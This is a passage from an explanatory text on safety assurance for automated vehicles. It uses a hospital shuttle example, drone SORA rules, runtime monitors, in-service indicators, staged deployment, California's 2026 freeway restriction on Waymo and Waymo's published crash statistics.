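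Experiments with an automated golf cart show what a simulator can leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues tested the cart in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart often failed to recognise a vehicle ahead, did not accelerate again after a braking command until it had stopped completely, and could not reliably detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The detector often mistook a panel with a picture of a car for a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. That error was partly due to the artificial laboratory setup, so physical tests can mislead too.

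In the virtual tests, the simulated laser scanner was too slow to run in full, so the team used only the part of its view directly ahead. Timing also varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. If a result changed after a software update, they could not be sure the update was the cause.

Simulation can still reveal failures that nobody predicted. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware.Universe replanned its path, then got stuck. The fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a specific position relative to each other, which a tester working from a list of scenarios would probably not have tried. The developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it. The simulation revealed this fault by combining vehicles and roads that its designers had already modelled. It could not have revealed a failure involving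 a person lying in the road unless someone had thought to include one, so even millions of simulated kilometres might leave the shuttle's claim about unlisted hazards almost as uncertain as before.

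## Can limits on deployment make up for the remaining uncertainty?

After 300,000 kilometres without an injury collision, the shuttle may still have a rate of one per 100,000 kilometres, ten times its target. The regulator could keep it off the road until the company has better evidence, or let it run under deployment conditions that keep the harm tolerable even if the true rate is that high. Burton and McDermid want regulators to use the second option to compensate for the uncertainty that a safety argument leaves.

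A deployment condition is a limit or duty attached to the permission to operate. Different conditions change different things, and each works only if some further assumption holds.

| What the condition does | Example for the shuttle | What it changes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the claim | One route, daylight, no snow | Which situations the argument has to cover | The shuttle or its operator notices dusk and snow in time |
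| Lowers severity | Speed cap | How hard the shuttle hits someone | The cap holds even when the software fails |
| Lowers exposure | Fleet limit, shorter hours | How many collisions to expect in a year | The operator keeps to the limit |
| Adds a second line of defence | Human supervisor, runtime monitor, safe stop | How many errors end in harm | The defence works in the cases where the shuttle fails |
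| Provides redress | Compulsory insurance | Who pays afterwards | Victims can establish their claim |

Narrowing the claim works best on doubts someone already has. For example, the operator suspends the service in snow because an engineer worried about snow. Narrowing the claim also removes unknown hazards that occur only outside the new limits, such as those of night driving, but not unknown hazards on the route in daylight. A speed cap or a fleet limit reduces harm from almost any cause, so these two conditions most strengthen the shuttle's claim about unlisted hazards, which neither tests nor simulation could settle.

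### Fleet size, speed and insurance

Suppose the operator wants to run ten shuttles, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year. At the highest rate that the record allows, the expected number of injury collisions per year is:

10 × 20,000 km × (1 / 100,000 km) = 2

A cap of two vehicles brings this down to 0.4.

| | Ten shuttles | Two shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per year | 200,000 km | 40,000 km |
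| Expected injury collisions per year at the highest rate | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one in a year at that rate | 86% | 33% |
| Expected injury collisions per year if the shuttle meets its target | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Time needed to drive 3 million km | 15 years | 75 years |

The cap limits the total harm but leaves the risk per kilometre unchanged, so somebody who steps in front of a shuttle is in as much danger as before. The cap also slows the collection of safety evidence, as the last row shows. The company needs about 3 million kilometres without an injury collision to show that it meets the target, so a regulator who sets a very low cap may never find out whether it was necessary.

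Fleet limits are more valuable against faults that all the vehicles share. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that software fails systematically. Given the same input in the same state, it always produces the same output. If ten shuttles run the same software, a fault in it can therefore cause collisions with any of them. Suppose a faulty update causes one injury collision per 1,000 kilometres, and the operator takes a week to notice and withdraw it. Ten shuttles drive about 3,850 kilometres in a week, so they would cause nearly four collisions. If the operator had installed the update on only two of them, the expected number would be below one.

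A lower speed makes collisions less severe because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. Halving the shuttle's speed from 25 to 12.5 km/h cuts the energy to a quarter. It also prevents some collisions, since the stopping distance falls from 11.6 to 4.3 metres by the formula in the safety case. The lower speed would do little to protect a person lying in the road whom no sensor detects, because a heavy vehicle that rolls over someone can kill them even at walking pace.

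Insurance makes sure that somebody can pay for injuries, which matters when the company is small or the victim would struggle to prove a defect. It doesn't directly prevent injuries. An insurer might charge more for a dangerous fleet, but with only 300,000 kilometres of driving data, it can't judge the shuttle's collision rate any better than the regulator can.

### How drone rules trade limits for evidence

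Regulators usually decide case by case how much evidence a speed cap or a fenced route can replace. European drone rules make this exchange most explicit through SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), added the current version, 2.5, to the guidance on EU drone rules. SORA applies to flights that are too risky for the everyday drone rules but not risky enough to require full aircraft certification.

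EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the full method, which aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid one another by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. EASA chose these values so that drones put bystanders at no greater risk than crewed aviation does.

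A calculation with invented figures shows why an operating limit can replace evidence. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is the rate at which operators lose control of the drone, multiplied by the average number of deaths each time. Suppose a loss of control over a suburb kills 0.1 people on average. To meet the ground target, operators may lose control only once in 100,000 hours. Over land with a thousandth of the population density, they may lose control once in 100 hours. By the formula for records without failures, an operator would need about 300,000 hours of flying to demonstrate the suburban standard, which nobody can do, but only about 300 hours to demonstrate the rural one, which a small company can.

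SORA uses classes instead of such figures. The operator looks up the ground risk class in a table, using the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density below it. The operator can then subtract points for measures that reduce the risk, and each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction. An air risk class from a to d describes how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI. The table in this section is for a drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second, in airspace of class b.

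| | Suburb | Suburb, with a parachute worth one point | Remote area |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 5,000 | Under 5,000 | Under 5 |
| Ground risk class | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| SAIL | V | IV | II |
| Evidence about the design | Type certificate from EASA | Design verification report from EASA | The national authority may accept the designer's own statement |
| Required robustness: system safety and reliability | High | Medium | Operator need not show it |
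| Required robustness: crew training | High | Medium | Low |

EASA's definition of robustness separates residual risk from assurance uncertainty. Robustness combines integrity, which is how much a measure reduces the risk, with assurance, which is how certain that reduction is. The lower of the two determines the level of robustness. A parachute that works very well still has low robustness and gets no points if the operator offers only a declaration. For medium assurance the operator generally has to supply evidence, and for high assurance the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

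The method also covers drones that leave their permitted area. The operator has to examine the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, but at least 5 and at most 35 kilometres. A drone that flies on weaker evidence must have better means of staying in its permitted area. For example, if the surrounding land is a dense city without very large crowds, where buildings would shelter most people from a drone of this size, the drone needs medium containment at SAIL II but only low containment at SAIL V.

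Even the population density can be wrong. EASA notes that density maps often rely on census data, which may show shopping, leisure and industrial areas as empty although they are crowded for part of the day. A speed limit can also fail. SORA bases the ground risk class on the fastest speed a pilot could command, rather than the planned speed, because a drone out of control may exceed the planned speed. The same objection applies to a shuttle whose speed is capped only by software. A motor that cannot turn fast enough to exceed the cap would be better evidence that the shuttle will stay within it.

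SORA's levels are expert judgements, and EASA warns against using the method as a checklist. SORA covers only deaths among people not involved in the flight, leaves out insurance and damage to critical infrastructure, and does not apply to drones that carry passengers.

Regulators could not simply copy the drone approach for road vehicles. The harm from a falling drone depends largely on how many people are below, which regulators can estimate fairly well from a map, but the harm from a shuttle depends on whether its sensors cope with the people and weather in front of it. A shuttle may be more dangerous near ten pedestrians on a dark, wet street than near a hundred in a sunny square, so the regulator needs to know how well it performs in each condition.

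### Finding out where a target holds

ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, requires developers to tell the team building the larger system if an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes this duty and proposes a test for cases where a component meets a target in one condition but may not meet it in another. The vehicle team can use the result to identify which condition to exclude from the operational design domain.

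Patel and Jung studied software that finds cars in laser-scanner data. Four neural networks examine each scan. If they disagree about where a car is, or are not confident that there is one, the system rejects the detection. Developers can set the threshold for rejection so strictly that wrong detections make up no more than, say, 1% of those accepted. But this limit is statistically guaranteed only for data like those used to set the threshold. Patel and Jung therefore set thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another, for example from clear weather to rain or from near to far objects.

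One threshold, set in clear weather with a limit of 10%, let through about 9% wrong detections there and 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the system's uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones gave no warning, since it was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain. The score compares correct detections with wrong ones, but doesn't show that wrong ones have become more common. A manufacturer who checked only this score could have concluded that rain made no difference. (The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.)

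At the stricter 1% limit, some thresholds still worked after a change of condition, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. The system kept its error rate down by ignoring most of the cars it had found. For the shuttle, this would mean little needless braking but many missed vehicles. Patel and Jung therefore want a second target that limits missed objects.

Even these results depend on counting every scan as separate evidence, although successive scans in one of the datasets were only half a second apart and showed nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer. Most of the others had too few recordings even to set a threshold. For a limit of 1%, developers need at least 299 independent recordings without a wrong detection to set the threshold, and another 368 to test it. The larger of the two test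 collections had 150 recordings, of which 24 showed rain in daylight.

Patel and Jung list several remedies for cases where the test shows that the target does not hold in rain. Developers can set a separate threshold for rain, or the manufacturer can add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle or exclude rain from the domain. If the test is inconclusive, they would treat rain as unverified and record more data. An inconclusive test would therefore be a reason to stop the shuttle service in rain until that data is recorded, although nobody has shown that rain is dangerous. A separate threshold works only if the shuttle can detect rain, so the safety argument must also account for the rain sensor's errors.

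### Software that watches the software

A condition can also require the vehicle to check itself while driving. An **uncertainty wrapper** is software around a trained model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. A **safety supervisor** checks for outputs that could be dangerous and triggers a safer response, such as switching to a simpler algorithm with a proven record, slowing down, stopping, or asking a human to take over.

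Kläs and colleagues calculated how much such checks are worth, using an invented example of a car that has to recognise stop signs in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning must be below 0.2%. They combine the evidence in this formula:

*p* ≤ *f* × (1 − *o* − *d*) + *o* × (1 − *g*)

Here *f* is an upper limit on the miss rate from tests, and *o* is the probability that the car is outside the conditions it was tested for. The monitor catches a share *d* of the misses, and the car detects a share *g* of the times it is outside those conditions. Because nobody can test everything outside those conditions, Kläs and colleagues assume that the car always misses the sign when it is outside them. The table adds one consideration at a time.

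| What the calculation includes | Highest miss rate allowed in tests |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning shows when the car leaves Germany | 0.25% |
| One test label in a thousand is wrong | 0.15% |

The two checks let the developers pass with a miss rate of 0.25% instead of 0.15%, but one wrong label in a thousand cancels that gain. The developers also need evidence of how well the monitor works. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses, or over 40%, but at the confidence level Kläs and colleagues require, the developers can assume only that it catches 30%.

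Kläs and colleagues give no numerical credit to most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because developers lack a representative set of such inputs for measuring how many each method catches. Satellite positioning is an exception, because engineers can estimate how reliably it detects a border. Kläs and colleagues still recommend the other methods as a last line of defence, since these may catch hazards that everyone else overlooked.

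Burton and McDermid argue more generally that if engineers could describe exactly when the monitor should intervene, they could build the main system to handle those situations. A monitor adds protection against unforeseen situations only if it works from a fundamentally different model and can detect what the main system cannot. The shuttle's laser scanner comes close to meeting this condition because it does not have to recognise pedestrians.

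### Safe stops and human supervisors

When a driverless vehicle can no longer cope, regulations require it to stop with as little risk as possible. Engineers call the resulting state a **minimal risk condition**. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, emphasise that this is only the least dangerous state available at that moment, not necessarily a safe one. A car on the hard shoulder of a motorway is still in danger, and so is anyone who gets out of it.

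Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons for such a stop in privately owned cars, from flash ice and lost radio contact to passengers who interfere with the driving. They found that the rules cover the stop in some detail but cover little of what happens next. Under EU rules, the vehicle may move on only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. In Germany, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can suggest another if the vehicle requests one. Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move the vehicle if the system cannot do it. None of these rules specifies what to do with a vehicle that still partly works, for instance one that has lost its backup power supply.

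Other researchers have proposed smaller operating domains for vehicles with reduced abilities, so that a car might continue slowly in freezing weather instead of stopping. This keeps it from blocking the road, but the manufacturer then has to argue that the car is safe in that state too.

Regulators often want a human in reserve. Burton and McDermid list what a person needs in order to overrule an automated system effectively:

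- an understanding of the system's limits and of what an intervention would cause, including the ethical issues
- enough time to think about them
- information that does not come from the system itself
- the ability to carry out an action that may rarely be necessary

They also warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to approve whatever the system recommends without properly checking it.

A remote supervisor of the shuttle cannot react quickly enough for some tasks. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels 21 metres in three seconds. A supervisor who needs that long to notice a pedestrian and press a button would be too late for anyone within the 20 metres at which the detector is supposed to work. The same person could easily help a shuttle that has been stuck behind a delivery van for two minutes. A regulator should therefore give human supervision credit for resolving delays like this, but hardly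 any for preventing imminent collisions.

Another limit is that remote operators have to stay alert while almost nothing happens, and may have to look after several vehicles at once. In an emergency, they must suddenly make a great effort after a long quiet period, sometimes with incomplete data and late in a shift. Kröger and Brettin therefore consider errors likely, though perhaps less so as operators gain experience. They base this on an analysis of the job rather than measurements of operators' performance, but it fits the Tempe crash, in which the safety driver was looking at a phone.

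The problem gets worse as the system improves, because the supervisor has less to do and gets less practice. Burton and McDermid suggest that operators rehearse critical actions, as pilots do in simulators. Rehearsal maintains skill, but it cannot keep someone alert through many uneventful journeys. Ice or a failed radio network could also stop all ten shuttles at once, and a supervisor who can comfortably manage one stranded vehicle would then have to manage ten.

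### Waymo loses its freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the deployment permit for Waymo's service, which was already running, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV had found that the company's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety".

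Three Waymo vehicles entered the same active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the order covers only California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a driverless Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (2026).

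The incidents show how much a limit on where a vehicle may drive depends on the vehicle itself. A map can mark a freeway or a city boundary in advance, but the edge of a construction site may appear overnight, so the car has to recognise it from cones, signs and barriers. When it fails, it drives into a place that its safety case may never have covered, and the company doesn't find out until somebody reports it.

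Three vehicles entered the same closure, which also suggests a shared weakness. The site could have contributed, since badly placed cones might mislead three human drivers too. But software that misreads a closure once will probably misread it again, and the workers behind the cones face that risk every time another vehicle from the fleet passes.

The DMV responded by narrowing the safety claim to city streets, where driverless service continues. Driverless cars may no longer use freeways, either to carry passengers or for testing. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo said it would continue testing with trained specialists, so human supervision now replaces driverless operation on freeways. How well this protects workers compared with a ban depends on how quickly those specialists react at freeway speed.

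Some freeway trips will presumably move to city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. A condition that removes one risk can therefore add to another, and a regulator would need figures for both kinds of road to know whether the trade-off was worthwhile. But the danger to construction workers was specific enough that the DMV had good reason not to wait for those figures.

Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026, and the DMV said that the company's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo needed evidence that those steps had solved the problem, just as it had for its original claim about freeway driving, and the evidence turned out to be too weak. The new restriction remains until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Because the restriction covers only one type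 of road, the DMV could impose it without deciding whether Waymo's cars are safe overall.

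## Can monitoring in service reduce the remaining uncertainty?

The shuttle operator still needs to run 2.7 million kilometres without an injury collision to show that the service meets its target. Ten shuttles would take 13.5 years to cover that distance and two would take 67.5 years, so limiting the fleet to protect the public also delays the evidence needed to lift the limit.

Evidence from injury collisions is the slowest to accumulate, but the safety case also rests on many smaller assumptions, some of which the operator can check within months.

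### Watching the assumptions

Burton and McDermid use the term **continuous assurance** for collecting evidence during service about whether the safety argument still holds, and revising the argument when it does not. Continuous assurance is used to find flaws in the reasoning that justified putting the vehicle on the road, whereas the shuttle's runtime checks keep it safe from moment to moment.

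Burton and McDermid suggest watching four things: the surroundings, the way people interact with the system, the system itself, and the argument. For the shuttle, the company might agree on the following indicators (all the thresholds are invented):

| | Assumption | Indicator | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten kilometres | Braking events per kilometre | More than one every eight kilometres over a quarter |
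| People | Supervisors seldom have to help | Interventions per 1,000 kilometres | Twice the usual rate for a month |
| System | The detector misses fewer than three pedestrians in a thousand | People for whom only the laser scanner triggered the brakes | 12 or more in 5,000 encounters |
| Argument | The tests apply to the software in use | Claims whose evidence comes from an older version | Any such claim |

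UL 4600 calls a measurement of this kind a **safety performance indicator**. Engineers attach it to a particular claim in the safety case and set a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes the indicator's purpose as checking whether the assumptions behind a claim hold.

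**Lagging** indicators record harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, while **leading** indicators record what tends to come before it, such as near misses. Leading indicators are valuable because the events they record are more frequent. Ten shuttles brake for about 5,000 pedestrians a quarter. The detector will miss about 6 of them if it is as good as it was in the tests, and about 15 if it is at its limit. If 12 misses trigger a review, the good detector would be reviewed needlessly in about 3% of quarters, and the one at the limit would be caught in about 82%. Two shuttles would need fifteen months to encounter 5,000 pedestrians, which is a long time but much less than 67.5 years.

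Monitoring is difficult because a detector cannot report the people it misses. Schubert and colleagues use the same example, a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and suggest proxy measures. Engineers can run several networks side by side and record how much they disagree, or switch off random parts of one network and check whether its output changes. They can also record conditions known to affect detection, such as weather, time of day and speed. The shuttle's proxy is the laser scanner. When it triggers the brakes for something the detector did not report, staff check the recording to see whether it was a person. But the scanner's beam passes over anyone lying in the road, so the count of missed people would stay reassuringly low even if both sensors missed people who had collapsed.

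A leading indicator is also useful only if it is connected with harm. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested this on SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance will look more dangerous in the crash about 88% of the time.

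That is good enough for following trends but not for judging single events. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of crashes and 15% of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. The threshold would produce about 19,000 false alarms for every correct one. Driverless vehicles may also crash in different ways from people, so the test would need to be repeated on data from driverless vehicles.

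Burton and McDermid concede that engineers often recognise a leading indicator only when they analyse what went wrong. In January 2023 they knew of no public data on such monitoring in the car industry, though they cite a health care project that compared patient data with the causes of harm the safety analysis had predicted. They also leave open how to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, such as a week of unusual crowds.

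### What changes after a review

Suppose the hospital opens a new outpatient wing, and the shuttles now have to brake for someone every five kilometres instead of every ten. Burton and McDermid's three layers describe who can respond to such a change.

At the technical and human layer, the response is immediate. The shuttle slows down when its sensors disagree, or a supervisor steps in. This doesn't require revising the safety case, but nobody learns from the event unless it is recorded.

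Management has to review the argument, because with twice as many encounters the permitted miss rate falls from 3 in a thousand to 1.5. The detector missed 1.25 in a thousand during the tests, so it may still be good enough. But the upper limit from those tests was 2.6 in a thousand, so the engineers no longer have adequate evidence for their claim. They can run more tests, improve the detector or restrict the service, for example by lowering the speed outside the new wing. According to Burton and McDermid, companies in other industries often do maintenance checks more frequently when a hazard is new or getting worse.

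Regulators can see whether other fleets have the same problem, which no single company can. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, under which a separate in-use regulator would compare accident rates with a target. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the target, the regulator would work with that manufacturer to improve the vehicle and its safety argument. If all makes exceeded it, the technical rules might be at fault, and the regulator would seek to change them.

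Burton and McDermid also want regulators to collect leading indicators for whole fleets, such as the number of human interventions, software updates and changes to the safety case. These are easy to count but hard to interpret. For example, a company that changes its safety case every month may have a bad system, or it may check its data more carefully than other companies do.

### What manufacturers have to report

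The UN rules make part of this mandatory. The draft global technical regulation requires manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Regulation 185 also has monitoring and reporting provisions, and the guidance for both texts includes templates for short-term and periodic reports, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. The EU's 2022 rules already require manufacturers to give approval authorities data from vehicles in use, according to a recital on EUR-Lex.

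It is less clear what happens after an occurrence is reported. Under a proposed passage in the guidance, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not always have to take corrective action, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is reasonable when, for example, a drunk driver hits a shuttle standing at a bus stop. But it means the manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether its own product needs fixing.

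GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a further clarification proposed by the engineering society SAE. A weakness found in service would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. But nobody knows the frequency of a rare event. If ten shuttles knock down one cyclist in a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 such collisions per million kilometres. A manufacturer could argue for the low end and a regulator for the high end, and the proposal does not settle which of them must accept the other's estimate.

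The drafters are still working on basic definitions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from October 2026 criticises the definition of "critical occurrence" as logically inconsistent and notes that the report templates classify damage in conflicting ways. The Commission has proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for **delta-V**, the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. The Commission also wants the reports to include leading indicators, and it wants an explicit path from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.

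A delta-V threshold would make reports from different companies easier to compare, but it works badly for pedestrians. If a three-tonne shuttle hits a 70-kilogram person at 25 km/h, the shuttle's speed changes by only about 0.6 km/h. The rules need a separate criterion for pedestrians, or the most important collisions could fall below the threshold.

### Expanding in stages

Like the shuttle operator, aviation has long needed evidence from service to prove that service is safe. An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer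 record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out this "bootstrapping" argument mathematically for automated vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises their method as connecting a policy of staged deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of no failures over a limited future period.

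The shuttle can illustrate the idea. As before, the assessor was 90% confident before the road trial that the engineers had reached their goal of 0.1 injury collisions per million kilometres. If they did not, the rate is some unknown higher number *x*. After *n* million kilometres without an injury collision, the chance of driving another *m* million without one is at least the smallest value, over all possible *x*, of

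(0.9e^(−0.1(*n*+*m*)) + 0.1e^(−*x*(*n*+*m*))) / (0.9e^(−0.1*n*) + 0.1e^(−*xn*))

A very high *x* hardly matters because the clean record makes it implausible, and a low *x* means few collisions. The worst value is in between, at roughly two to four collisions per million kilometres. The table shows a plan that starts with two shuttles and expands after each year without an injury collision. The last two columns give the highest chance of at least one injury collision during the year.

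| Year | Shuttles | Clean record at the start | Assessor 90% confident beforehand | Assessor 50% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 300,000 km | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 340,000 km | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 440,000 km | 3.4% | 11.6% |

These figures are far lower than the 33% for two shuttles and 86% for ten that the driving record alone could not rule out. The difference comes entirely from the assessor's confidence in the safety case. If that confidence is misplaced, the figures are wrong, although the small fleet in the first year limits how many people could be harmed.

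Staging also does little to speed up the proof. After three clean years, the record would cover 640,000 kilometres, and the 90% assessor's confidence that the shuttle meets its target of one per million would have risen only from 92% to 94%. Staging instead gives the regulator a series of modest predictions, each covering a period short enough for the evidence to support it.

These predictions, like the earlier calculations, fail if conditions change, and expansion often brings a longer route or new software. The operator should therefore change one thing at a time where it can, for example by adding shuttles on the old route before opening a new one. The risks of the stages also add up, so a regulator who looks only at the coming year could approve one small risk after another without deciding whether the total is acceptable.

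Waiting for the first collision stops being useful as a fleet grows, because a large fleet will have collisions even if it is very safe. A hundred shuttles that met the engineers' goal would still have an injury collision about once every five years. For a fleet that size, the regulator has to judge the rate of collisions instead.

### When old evidence still counts

If monitoring reveals a weakness and the developers retrain the detector, the monitoring record then describes software that is no longer in use. According to a paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in regulated vehicles do not learn while driving. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before releasing it under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

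Doubt about the update then limits how much confidence the old version's record can give in the new one. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the update did no harm. In the worst case the two doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 15%, and the assessor can be only 85% confident in the new version. More kilometres with the old version could reduce only the first doubt.

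*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds the same limit when a vehicle moves to a new setting. In its worked example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the safety claim. The assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, because adverse situations make up 9% of the driving there, compared with 14% in the old setting. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the safety claim rises to 84.4% without earlier evidence, or to about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting. Beyond those 1,000 scenarios, more evidence from the old setting adds almost nothing, while further driving in the new setting helps more.

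A company that updates its software often should therefore focus on showing that each update is harmless. The shuttle's engineers could replay all 4,000 recorded encounters through both versions. If the new detector finds everyone the old one found, plus some of the five people the old one missed, the engineers have a good reason to count the old version's record as evidence for the new one. If it finds three of those five but misses four people the old one found, the overall detection rate has barely changed, but the old record is of little use for judging who is now at risk.

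In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a way to update models without a new approval each time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would rely on a management system covering the company's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Repairs would reach the road sooner, and a slow approval can also lead to deaths if it leaves a known weakness in service. But a sound process is only indirect evidence about a particular model, so the operator should still try each update on two shuttles first.

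### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's cars, unlike the shuttle, accumulate distance quickly. Waymo says they were driving more than 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week at an earlier stage of its growth. At that rate, they would cover the 2.7 million kilometres the shuttle still lacks in about three days.

Waymo has published its own analysis of 271.3 million miles that its vehicles drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with crashes involving human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas.

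| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges are based on about 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes, the counts implied by the published figures, and assume that the human benchmark is exact. Waymo plots its own 95% intervals and describes the reductions as statistically significant.

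The benchmark is not exact, however, and deserves more scrutiny than the statistical error. It comes from police records, which miss the many crashes that people never report. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction the reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion still holds. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes sense because a robotaxi spends more time in busy districts than the average car does, but it makes the result depend on a model.

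The benefit differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Since Waymo wrote the analysis, an outside check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and non-crashes from the federal reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

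The study supports Waymo's main conclusion with a different method, but IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily, so the data are not wholly separate. Waymo's website also quotes an IIHS research chief under the heading of research partners. The results also vary more between cities. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and only Waymo's benchmark is adjusted for where its cars drive.

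No such comparison exists for the other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale ...".

**Deaths.** Waymo does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The national rate also includes fast rural roads that Waymo's cars do not use. The low number of serious crashes is encouraging, but it does not establish the death rate.

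Early figures from a new city can overstate or understate safety. IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, where it had little data, while Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. A regulator can learn little from either figure about a city with snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so nobody could have used it to foresee the problem with construction closures that led California to suspend Waymo's freeway service.

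The total combines miles driven by many software versions, so it can hide a fault in the newest one. If the latest version had doubled the rate of injury crashes during the last 10 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.5%. The figures have hardly changed since Waymo (2026) reported on the first 220 million miles, but this is weak reassurance because those miles make up most of the new total. Waymo could detect the doubled rate by tracking each version separately. In four weeks at 4 million miles a week, it would expect about 11 injury crashes at the old rate and 21 at the doubled rate. A large fleet can therefore reveal a bad update within a month, but people are hurt before it does.

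### Is the public part of an experiment?

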